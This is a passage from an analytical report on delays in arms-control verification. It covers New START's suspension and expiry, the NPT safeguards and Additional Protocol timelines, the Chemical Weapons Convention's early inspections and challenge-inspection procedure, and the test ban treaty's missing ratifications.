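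Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In August, during talks about resuming inspections, Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's limits, but it stopped sharing data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

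The State Department later reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The limit was still in force, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to count the warheads.

New START was in force for 5,479 days before it expired on 5 February 2026. There were no inspections for at least the last 2,137 of those days (39 per cent), counting from the end of March 2020.

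### Causes inside and outside the treaties

| Interval | Days | Main cause | Inside or outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I: signature to Russian approval | 462 | Soviet collapse | Outside |
| START I: Russian approval to entry into force | 761 | Ukrainian bargaining over the NPT | Outside |
| START I: entry into force to first baseline inspection | 86 | 45-day waiting period, then a later start than the rules allowed | Partly inside |
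| START I expiry to New START signature | 124 | Fixed expiry date; unfinished talks | Both |
| New START: signature to entry into force | 303 | Senate bargaining | Outside |
| New START: entry into force to first inspection | 67 | 60-day preparation period | Inside |
| New START: pause to suspension | at least 1,057 | Pandemic, then sanctions and war | Outside |
| New START: suspension to expiry | 1,080 | War in Ukraine | Outside |

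Verification details accounted for little of the time after signature, even though START I had 12 types of inspection. The commission did most of its work while governments waited for Ukraine, so its ten sessions probably did not delay entry into force. The details affected timing more before signature, when negotiators had to agree on the inspection rules.

Some of New START's terms did make outside events more damaging. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, so after 2021 the parties could not extend it again under its terms. It also provided no substitute for inspections when travel became impossible. A future treaty could, for example, allow repeated extensions and require remote checks while inspections are paused. Neither measure would have stopped a government that had decided to shut inspectors out.

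### The position in late 2026

As of December 2026, the United States and Russia have no treaty limits on their long-range nuclear weapons and no inspections of them. Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits after it expired. Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new arrangement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to avoid drastic steps for six months. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

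On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman had said that talks to replace New START should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

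New START took 742 days from the London meeting to the first inspection. At that pace, talks that began on 5 December 2026 would lead to a first inspection in mid-December 2028. An agreement that included China, which has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces, would probably take longer.

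## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: each country needs its own inspection agreement

Ukraine's accession to the NPT allowed START I to enter into force in December 1994, but it did not by itself give inspectors access to Ukrainian reactors. Ukraine still needed a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that allowed the agency to inspect its nuclear material. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan brought their safeguards agreements into force between 1995 and 2000, according to the 2000 NPT Review Conference's *Final Document*.

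The NPT aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. Every other party promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. Article III requires these inspections but leaves their terms to later agreements with the IAEA, so the treaty was in force for almost two years before anyone could inspect under it.

| Date | Step | Days after entry into force |
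|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1968 | Treaty opens for signature | −612 |
| 5 March 1970 | Entry into force | 0 |
| 1 September 1970 | Deadline for the original parties to start safeguards talks | 180 |
| 20 April 1971 | IAEA's Board approves a model agreement | 411 |
| 9 February 1972 | First agreement takes effect, in Finland | 706 |
| 1 March 1972 | Deadline for the original parties' agreements | 727 |
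| 21 February 1977 | Agreement with the Euratom states takes effect | 2,545 |
| 2 December 1977 | Japan's agreement takes effect | 2,829 |
| 15 May 1997 | IAEA's Board approves the model Additional Protocol | 9,933 |

### Three named states and forty others

Under Article IX, the treaty would enter into force, with no waiting period, once its three depositaries (Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States) and forty other signatories had ratified it. Britain ratified in November 1968. The US Senate put off its vote after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and approved the treaty in March 1969. The United States and the Soviet Union then waited to deposit their ratifications on the same day, 5 March 1970. By then more than forty other states had ratified, so the two countries in effect chose the date the treaty entered into force.

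The entry-into-force clause did not name any of the non-nuclear states best able to build a bomb. West Germany, Italy and Japan had signed but did not ratify until 1975 or 1976. Requiring their ratification would have delayed entry into force by about six years, if nothing else had changed.

### The deadlines in Article III

Article III, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026), gave the original parties 180 days to start negotiating inspection agreements with the IAEA. The agreements had to enter into force within 18 months of the start of talks. A state that joined later had to begin talks by the day it deposited its ratification, so it had at most 18 months from that day to bring its agreement into force.

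When the first deadline passed, the standard terms did not yet exist. The IAEA's Board of Governors had set up a committee, open to all the agency's members, to write them. The committee produced a model agreement known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It requires a state to declare all its nuclear material and keep accounts of it. Inspectors check the accounts by visiting facilities and taking samples, and use seals and cameras between visits. These agreements are called comprehensive safeguards agreements because they cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities.

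The Board approved the model in April 1971, which left the original parties about ten months to sign and ratify their own versions. Finland finished first, and a few others finished by 1 March 1972, but most did not.

Some states went decades without the required agreement. In May 2000, thirty years after the treaty took effect, 51 of its 182 non-nuclear parties had no comprehensive agreement in force, and all 51 had missed their deadlines. The 2000 NPT Review Conference listed them by name. Judging by when they joined, about 20 of the 51 were already parties without an agreement in 1980, and about 30 in 1990. These counts are minimums because they omit states, such as North Korea, that lacked an agreement at the time but obtained one before 2000.

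Most of the 51, including Haiti, Palau and the Seychelles, had little or nothing to inspect, though they also included Niger, a large exporter of uranium. The IAEA offered states without substantial nuclear activities a simplified procedure, but many didn't use it. The treaty set no penalty for lateness. The main pressure came from another part of Article III, which forbids parties to export nuclear material or equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspections cover the material. This gave governments that wanted foreign reactor fuel a strong reason to conclude an agreement, but gave those without reactors almost none.

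By June 2025 only three parties still had no agreement, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* identifies them as Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Somalia had ratified the NPT in 1970, so its agreement was about 54 years late.

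That leaves Equatorial Guinea, which joined the treaty in 1984. The IAEA's Board has approved an inspection agreement for it, but the IAEA's (2026) record of the country's treaties lists no such agreement as concluded. The country may soon have something to inspect, as Nuclear Engineering International reports that it has signed a memorandum with Russia on nuclear cooperation, including power generation.

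A signed inspection agreement can still take years to enter into force. Guinea-Bissau signed its agreement in April 2013 and brought it into force in June 2022, according to the IAEA (2026).

### Why an existing agency did not remove the delay

The IAEA was nearly 13 years old when the NPT took effect. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed it in December 1953. Governments approved its founding statute on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force 279 days later, on 29 July 1957 (NPT Briefing Book, *The International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). Eisenhower mainly hoped the agency would reduce American and Soviet stocks of bomb material. Fischer, in *Looking back*, calls the agency's start "shaky" and says that by 1957 none of the four tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it was likely to be carried out soon.

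The IAEA's inspection rules of 1965, extended in 1966 and 1968, applied only to particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another. A government could accept inspection of an imported reactor while running a home-built plant without inspection. The NPT required inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use, so the IAEA needed new rules.

The IAEA also needed each state's consent. Its statute lets it inspect its own projects, but it can inspect anything else only where states ask it to. The older rules bound a state only once it had accepted them in an agreement that was in force, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The NPT obliged its parties to consent, but joining the treaty did not itself count as consent.

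Using an existing agency probably still saved time. It already had inspectors, a governing board and working relations with many nuclear operators, and the first agreement took effect less than ten months after the Board approved the model agreement.

### The Euratom states: terms first, ratification afterwards

Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community founded by a 1957 treaty, already checked nuclear material in several West European countries. These countries did not want a second set of inspectors duplicating the work, and some feared for their commercial secrets. The Soviet Union was reluctant to let a group of American allies inspect themselves. Shaker's history of the negotiations, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), treats Euratom as a "special case".

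The dispute had already affected the treaty's text. When the two superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967, they left the article on inspection blank. The version they agreed in January 1968 allowed states to conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which let the Euratom members negotiate as a group.

Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the NPT but held back their ratifications while they settled the inspection terms. They and the other non-nuclear members of Euratom signed a joint safeguards agreement with Euratom and the IAEA on 5 April 1973. It allowed the IAEA to use Euratom's inspections while still reaching its own conclusions. The five ratified the NPT on 2 May 1975, and the safeguards agreement took effect on 21 February 1977.

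The five took 661 days from their ratification, missing the 18-month deadline by less than four months, and almost seven years from the treaty's entry into force. The second figure is the better guide to when inspections reached Western Europe's nuclear industry, because the governments did much of their bargaining before ratifying, and the first figure therefore leaves out most of the delay.

Waiting gave them leverage, since the treaty would have been worth much less without West Germany. Japan also waited until June 1976 to ratify. Its safeguards agreement took effect 542 days later, six days before the deadline.

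### North Korea: six years without a baseline

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, which gave it until June 1987 to bring an agreement into force. The IAEA mistakenly sent it a draft based on the older rules for individual items, and allowed another 18 months after the error was discovered. North Korea also missed the new deadline, in December 1988. It said it would not sign while the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea. President George H. W. Bush announced their withdrawal in September 1991. North Korea signed its agreement in January 1992 and brought it into force on 10 April, 2,311 days after joining the treaty.

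Inspectors arrived in late May 1992, about six weeks later. By then a reactor at Yongbyon had been running for about six years and North Korea had separated some plutonium from its fuel. It declared a small amount, but the IAEA's samples suggested it had separated more. In early 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspect sites, and North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

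*UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (2011)* reports that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect, after talks with the United States. It also accepted normal inspection of the seven sites it had declared. A year later North Korea left the IAEA, although its safeguards agreement remained in force. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to check the original declaration, but it never finished. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

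The delay did lasting harm in North Korea's case, because the inspectors who arrived in 1992 had to reconstruct years of reactor operation from samples and from records that North Korea controlled. In 1987 the reactor was new, and inspectors would have had only a short record to check. North Korea might have refused inspection then too, but a refusal would have exposed the problem five years earlier.

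South Africa moved much faster. It joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and its inspection agreement took effect 68 days later, on 16 September. The agreement followed a standard text, and the government was willing because it had already dismantled its nuclear weapons and wanted other governments to believe it.

### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Iraq's safeguards agreement took effect on 29 February 1972, one day before the deadline. For nearly two decades inspectors checked the material that Iraq declared and reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq. Within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, part of it at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre that the IAEA had been inspecting.

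Inspections under comprehensive agreements had concentrated on declared facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, especially before the 1990s. He adds that the programmes they missed were exposed by other means or abandoned before producing a weapon, though exposing Iraq's took a war.

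Lawyers disagree about whether the weakness lay in the agreements or in how the IAEA used them. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer and the principal author of the model for the later protocol, argues that comprehensive agreements already gave the agency authority to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct (*The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Arms Control Association). *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (Arms Control Law, 2014) calls this a revisionist reading that emerged after the Gulf War, and says IAEA officials and states had understood the agreements differently for two decades.

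The wording of the model agreement supports Rockwood, since it covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, not just what a state declares. The 2000 review conference also endorsed the wider reading. But the dispute matters less for timing than it may seem. Whatever the agency's legal authority, its inspectors had little routine access beyond declared sites, and North Korea showed how easily a government could refuse a special request.

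### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA strengthened inspections in two steps. In June 1995 its Board endorsed measures that the agency could take under existing agreements. Further measures needed new legal authority, which a committee negotiated in 1996 and 1997. The Board approved the result, the model Additional Protocol, in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq and 27 years after the NPT took effect. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

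The protocol is voluntary, so the IAEA again had to obtain consent country by country. The time this took varied widely, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Australia signed in September 1997 and brought its protocol into force 80 days later. Austria, by then a Euratom member, signed in September 1998, but its protocol took effect only on 30 April 2004, together with those of Euratom's other non-nuclear members. That was just under seven years after the Board had approved the model, almost the same interval as in the 1970s. Algeria obtained the Board's approval in 2004 and signed in 2018, but had not brought its protocol into force by the end of 2024.

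By May 2000 the Board had approved protocols for 43 states with comprehensive agreements, and 12 were in operation. Five years later Disarmament Diplomacy still criticised "slow accession" and "inadequate implementation". According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements (75 per cent) had protocols in force at the end of 2024. The number had reached 138 by June 2025, and Guinea and Somalia have since brought it to 140.

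Some states without an additional protocol in force have significant nuclear programmes. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) lists no protocol for Argentina, which has nuclear power stations and its own enrichment technology. Iran has applied the protocol for limited periods but never ratified it.

Another kind of protocol reduces inspection. States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends much of their safeguards agreement. The original version suspended both the state's duty to submit a first report and the IAEA's right to check anything in the country. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and revised the standard text, but the change applies only to states that accept it. Twenty years later, 13 states were still using the old version. They count as having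 a comprehensive agreement in force, but the IAEA cannot inspect them and says it can no longer draw any conclusion about them.

The IAEA gives its fullest assurance, known as the broader conclusion, when it finds no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in a country. By June 2026 it had reached that conclusion for 75 states, according to the European Union, and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force.

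### What the postponed terms cost

The first inspection came at least 706 days after the NPT entered into force, since no safeguards agreement under the treaty was in force before Finland's. The time to full coverage depends on what inspectors were supposed to do. If the aim was to check declared material in the main industrial states without nuclear weapons, a reasonable end point is December 1977, when Japan's agreement took effect, 2,829 days (7.7 years) after the treaty did. If the aim included finding undeclared sites, coverage is still incomplete after more than 56 years.

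Postponing the inspection terms did help to get the treaty signed. The superpowers could not agree in 1967 on how to inspect Euratom's members, and a solution took until 1973. Waiting for it would have delayed the whole treaty, including its ban on acquiring weapons, by about five years. Much of the later delay did little damage because it involved countries, such as Palau, that posed no threat.

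Most of the agreements that followed copied the model almost word for word, so states gained little from negotiating them separately. The treaty could have made the standard terms apply automatically to any party that missed its deadline. That would have covered dozens of small states sooner and left North Korea openly in breach of inspection duties from 1987. But West Germany and Japan might have stayed out longer, or for good, because automatic terms would have weakened their bargaining position.

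Iraq concluded its inspection agreement on time, so an earlier deadline, even a strictly enforced one, would not have caught it. Handling a case like Iraq's requires a way to widen inspections without negotiating each agreement again. The NPT could have let the IAEA's Board revise the standard terms by a large majority and bind every party that did not withdraw. Governments seldom accept such clauses, and some would have refused to join the NPT over one. Because the treaty had no such clause, the agency had to ask each state separately for wider access after 1997, and states with something to hide could decline.

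## The Chemical Weapons Convention: four years to build an inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided the main cause of delay under the NPT. Its inspection rules are part of the treaty, so a state agrees to admit inspectors by joining and needs no separate agreement before the first visit. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they hold. It also created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses, so inspectors visit a large number of commercial plants as well as military sites, as Tucker notes in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*.

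The convention took 1,567 days to enter into force, almost a year longer than START I, but inspections began within weeks.

| Date | Step | Days after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 1993 | Convention opens for signature | −1,567 |
| 31 October 1996 | Hungary becomes the 65th state to ratify | −180 |
| 24 April 1997 | US Senate approves | −5 |
| 29 April 1997 | Entry into force | 0 |
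| 29 May 1997 | Deadline for the original members' declarations | 30 |
| June 1997 | First inspections | 33 at the earliest |
| Mid-November 1997 | First inspections of commercial plants | about 200 |
| May 2000 | Inspections of American commercial plants due to start | about 1,100 |

### Sixty-five ratifications and a deadline for the Senate

Negotiations began in 1968, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Negotiators agreed on the basic structure of a draft in 1984 and finished in September 1992, after the Gulf War revived fears of chemical attack.

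Under Article XXI, the convention would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The two-year minimum guaranteed governments some time to prepare, but it did not delay entry into force. To take effect on the earliest possible date, 13 January 1995, the convention needed its 65th ratification by 17 July 1994. Hungary provided it more than two years later. Waiting for ratifications took 1,387 days, or 89 per cent of the time between opening for signature and entry into force, and the fixed 180-day period took the rest.

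The clause did not name any states, so the convention could take effect without the United States and Russia, which had the two largest stockpiles. President Bill Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993, but Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee from 1995, opposed it. The administration abandoned a vote planned for September 1996 after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, raised objections. Seven weeks later, Hungary's ratification set the date the convention would take effect, which gave the Senate a deadline.

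If the United States had not ratified by 29 April 1997, it would have had no vote at the first conference of members, and the OPCW could not have hired Americans as inspectors. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and the government ratified the next day. Senators attached 28 conditions, including one that required the OPCW to have an internal auditing office. The OPCW set one up within weeks.

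Other governments also hurried to ratify. SIPRI counted 74 ratifications on 15 April, and the convention took effect two weeks later with 87 members. Because the date was already fixed, a state that waited mostly lost influence, whereas West Germany and Japan had gained leverage by staying out of the NPT. A large state could still bargain, however. Russia joined in early December, and *Implementation of the CWC After the Second Session* (Kelle 1997) describes how the other members created a director's post for it and accepted vaguer wording on whether inspected states had to pay inspectors' salaries.

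### What the preparatory commission did

A preparatory commission started work in The Hague in February 1993 and finished in 1997. Its expert groups drafted rules on matters such as safety, sampling and the protection of company secrets. The first conference of members, in May 1997, adopted more than 70 decisions in under three weeks, most of which the commission had already taken, according to Leklem in *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*. The nuclear test ban's commission, by contrast, is still waiting for its treaty to enter into force.

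The commission also trained inspectors for five months at 24 locations in 14 countries, according to the OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). The course ended with practice inspections in seven countries, including China, Germany and Japan. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), 135 people completed it. The OPCW hired 111 of them as soon as the convention took effect. The other 24 came from countries that had not yet ratified, and the OPCW hired 14 of those later in the year.

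The 111 included 42 specialists in chemical production, 29 in munitions and 17 analytical chemists. Leklem gives a higher figure of 138 inspectors for May 1997, plus 165 other staff. The difference may be headquarters staff whom the OPCW had also designated as inspectors.

The equipment was less ready. Members approved a list of inspection equipment in May 1997, but inspectors took no instruments for chemical analysis on any inspection that year. Technicians were still modifying the main one, a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, to work in a mode that limits what it reveals about a plant's chemicals. In that mode it identifies a substance by comparing it with the OPCW's own library, which covered less than a tenth of the relevant compounds. When inspectors at weapons sites needed a sample analysed, they relied on the host's equipment. Host governments also restricted the use of approved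 equipment during 37 inspections, often because of domestic standards, which slowed the work.

The commission had installed a computer system for declarations in time, but after experts from five countries audited its security, the OPCW decided not to load any declarations into it. Staff had to handle and photocopy paper declarations instead, which nobody had allowed for when setting staff numbers.

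Planning the budget took a lot of guesswork, because no one had run inspections like these before and governments disagreed about how to conduct them. Members approved almost $45 million for 1997. The OPCW left about 41 per cent of it unspent, more than half of which was for the inspectorate. It was still short of cash during the year because many members paid late. From May to August it had to cover salaries and rent while setting money aside for the commission's remaining bills, so it delayed hiring and equipment purchases.

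The commission also left some disputes unsettled, including who should pay for inspections of weapons sites and how to declare chemicals in low concentrations. According to Kelle, the OPCW's members assigned these and other questions to fourteen mediators, who had about ten weeks to resolve what governments had failed to agree on in four years. Four of the mediators produced compromise proposals, and members adopted one of them. Inspectors worked from a training manual based on the commission's drafts until January 2001, when the OPCW issued a formal inspection manual.

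The inspectorate probably did not need the full four years. The training course was short enough to fit within the 180-day waiting period, and the last practice inspections ended only after the convention had taken effect. A second group completed a very similar course between January and May 1998. Drafting the rules took much longer, but the extra time did not lead to agreement on the hardest questions.

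### The first seven months of inspections

The first inspectors went to American plants that were already destroying chemical weapons. By the end of 1997, the OPCW had completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries. Inspectors spent more than three quarters of their working days in the United States, mostly on round-the-clock monitoring of weapons destruction.

Inspectors also visited the sites that members had declared. They visited all 34 former weapons factories on schedule. On 2 November they finished the 24 sites that handled the most dangerous chemicals, and on 11 November, 196 days after entry into force, they finished the 26 weapons stores. Kelle reports that they met a 180-day limit for the stores, which fits the OPCW's date only if the limit ran from a day after entry into force.

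The convention requires separate agreements for many sites that set out the details of later inspections. If it had required them before the first visit, as the NPT in effect did, almost no inspections would have taken place in 1997. By the end of that year, the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states had approved two such agreements and five temporary arrangements for American destruction plants. Another 78 sites that inspectors had already visited still needed an agreement.

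### Why inspection could not outrun declarations

Each original member had 30 days to declare its weapons and relevant industry. Most missed the deadline.

| Date | Members | Declarations received | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 1997 | 87 | 31 | 36% |
| End of November 1997 | 102 | 70 | 69% |
| 31 December 1997 | 105 | 73 | 70% |
| End of April 1998 | 108 | 78 | 72% |

The November figures come from Kelle, the April figures from Leklem's *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency* (1998), and the other two rows from the OPCW. Many declarations were incomplete, including some from members of the Executive Council, which was urging other countries to file. Pakistan and the United States asked for copies of other countries' declarations while admitting that they had yet to finish or submit their own.

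Without a state's declaration, the OPCW did not know which plants to visit, so more inspectors would not have helped. A state that had declared nothing was subject only to challenge inspections, not routine ones.

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons and ingredients with few other uses. Schedule 2 contains important ingredients that industry also uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. The 1997 budget was based on far more industrial sites than members declared.

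| Kind of site | Assumed in the budget | Declared by the end of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 plants | 950 | 265 |
| Schedule 3 plants | 1,500 | 394 |
| Other organic chemical plants | 15,000 | 3,589 |

Members disagreed about the reason. Some blamed missing and incomplete declarations, while others suspected that governments had failed to identify all the plants they should declare. The OPCW could not tell who was right. The estimates may have been too high, but the United States, with its very large chemical industry, had declared none of its commercial plants.

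Even the data that arrived were hard to check. When one country exports a listed chemical to another, both should declare the shipment. In 1997 the OPCW could not match about 91 per cent of the declared transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals. Inspectors also found undeclared buildings and equipment inside declared weapons sites, which they could not have discovered from the paperwork alone.

Inspections of Schedule 2 plants did not begin until mid-November 1997. By the end of the year, inspectors had visited only four of these plants and no Schedule 3 plants.

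### Three years of delay over American plants

The US government filed its declaration on 29 May 1997, the last permitted day. The declaration left out commercial industry because Congress had not passed the implementing legislation needed to make private companies report their chemicals and admit inspectors.

| Date | Step | Months after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Senate passes an implementing bill | 1 |
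| November 1997 | House passes the bill, combined with sanctions on Russian firms | 6 |
| 21 October 1998 | Clinton signs the implementing law | 18 |
| June 1999 | Executive order tells agencies to write regulations | 26 |
| 30 December 1999 | Commerce Department issues regulations | 32 |
| 30 March 2000 | Deadline for companies to report | 35 |
| May 2000 | First plant inspections due | 36 |

Both houses had passed the bill within about six months, but the House had attached it to a measure punishing Russian firms that helped Iran's missile programme. The Senate put off action while the administration tried to tighten Russian export controls without sanctions. Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998 because of the sanctions. The chemical weapons provisions passed as part of a $500 billion spending package.

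Congress was responsible for the first 18 months of delay and the executive branch for the next 14, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* attributes to disputes between agencies. The second delay is easy to overlook because a law looks like the end of the process, but it accounted for about 45 per cent of the time between entry into force and the regulations.

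The United States filed its industry declarations nearly three years late by either of two reported deadlines. The Arms Control Association puts the deadline in July 1997, three months after the convention entered into force, while the OPCW says all initial declarations were due within 30 days. The US filing listed 84 sites that handled the more sensitive chemicals. The United States was still processing data on an estimated 475 others, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which was in charge.

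The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999. When it could not, it moved some of those inspections to other countries, and other members resented that their industries were bearing more of the burden. By May 2000 it had carried out more than 300 inspections of industrial sites outside the United States, some at subsidiaries of American companies.

The delay also weakened the United States diplomatically. Washington suspected Iran of hiding a stockpile and thought India's declaration incomplete, but was itself breaking the same rules. According to Leklem, several countries reportedly resisted pressure to ratify faster because the United States was late. José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, said "everybody expects the United States to set the example".

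Even with the regulations in place, the Commerce Department said it lacked the money and staff to host as many inspections as the OPCW wanted. It would not accept more than one team at a time, or inspections within a week of each other. It expected 18 American sites to receive a first inspection in 2000.

Inspectors had visited all the declared weapons sites of the original members by mid-February 1998, about 290 days after the convention entered into force. Full coverage took about 1,100 days, or three years, if American commercial plants are included. The longer figure is the better measure because the convention's drafters meant to cover civilian chemicals, and the United States was one of the main producers. Neither figure includes countries that joined later, such as Syria in 2013.

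### Challenge inspections

Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site, declared or not, in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop a request only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No member used this power in the convention's first 28 years, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

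Governments did use a milder procedure in 2026, under the article of the convention that provides for challenge inspections. On 5 March France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain formally asked Russia for clarification. Russia replied eight days later, and France followed up in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

The procedure for a challenge inspection is part of the explanation. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes it in detail. The accuser has to name the site, mark its boundary on a map and give the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. The accused state receives the site's location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It then has 24 hours to propose a different boundary. If the two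 sides still disagree 72 hours after the team arrives at the proposed boundary, that boundary stands. The accused state could therefore gain about four days to move evidence. It could also enlarge the area to give inspectors more buildings to search. Inside the site, it can cover equipment and remove papers to protect national security.

A request is also a public accusation. A guilty government has every reason to obstruct the inspectors, and an innocent one may do so because it is offended. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect can claim it has been cleared.

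The American implementing law of 1998 let the president block a challenge inspection in the United States on national security grounds, although the convention forbids refusal. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998) reported concern that other countries would copy this provision. American officials disliked it but thought nobody was likely to test it, and nobody has tested it so far.

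OPCW staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded members in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). It is therefore misdirected to criticise the OPCW for not using challenge inspections, as Busch and Pilat repeatedly do, according to a review of their book (NDU Press, 2018). The reviewer also suggests that using them may go further than member states want.

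The OPCW's explanation is that governments designed the procedure for a different security environment and have since preferred missions arranged case by case. Its staff have carried out such missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain, Germany and Malaysia. This preference is probably the most important reason, because when a host invites inspectors, or members agree on a special mission, a government can get many of the same facts without making a formal accusation.

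Syria is the hardest case for that view. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a research centre near Damascus. The OPCW announced the first visit for 29 January 2017, but Syria postponed it on security grounds. Inspectors arrived on 25 February but did not see every area. A second inspection that November found nothing wrong. American, British and French forces struck Barzah with missiles in April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma.

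Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead, since they had enough intelligence to identify the site. The argument is strong on procedure, but inspectors might have achieved little, because Syria had already shown that it could keep them waiting for weeks, and chlorine has many legitimate uses and leaves little trace. Still, a request would have tested the power to demand such inspections, and a refusal would have clearly breached the convention.

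Long disuse also has practical effects. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had still not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had given no information on radio frequencies. About a quarter had not arranged the two-year visas the convention requires. Inspectors train regularly for challenge inspections and held a practice inspection in Brazil in 1999. In one early trial, a chemical sample sat at the host country's point of entry for more than 15 months.

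Syria's government has changed since Greengarden wrote. In May 2026 an OPCW team, supported by the new authorities, found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions there, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). A funding shortfall may force the OPCW to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in the country. The organisation is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its dues, according to Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

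## The nuclear test ban: monitoring without entry into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, whereas any 65 states could bring the Chemical Weapons Convention into force. The test ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and on 5 December 2026, 11,029 days later, nine of the 44 ratifications were still missing. Governments have nevertheless built most of the sensor network the treaty calls for, and it has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

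### Forty-four names, nine of them missing

Under Article XIV, reproduced in the United Nations' *2010 Treaty Event* (2010), the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The two-year minimum passed in September 1998. If all nine remaining states ratified on 5 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 3 June 2027.

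| Missing state | Signed | Ratification |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1996 | Never |
| Egypt | 1996 | Never |
| Iran | 1996 | Never |
| Israel | 1996 | Never |
| United States | 1996 | Senate voted against it in 1999 |
| Russia | 1996 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew in 2023 |
| India | No | Never |
| North Korea | No | Never |
| Pakistan | No | Never |

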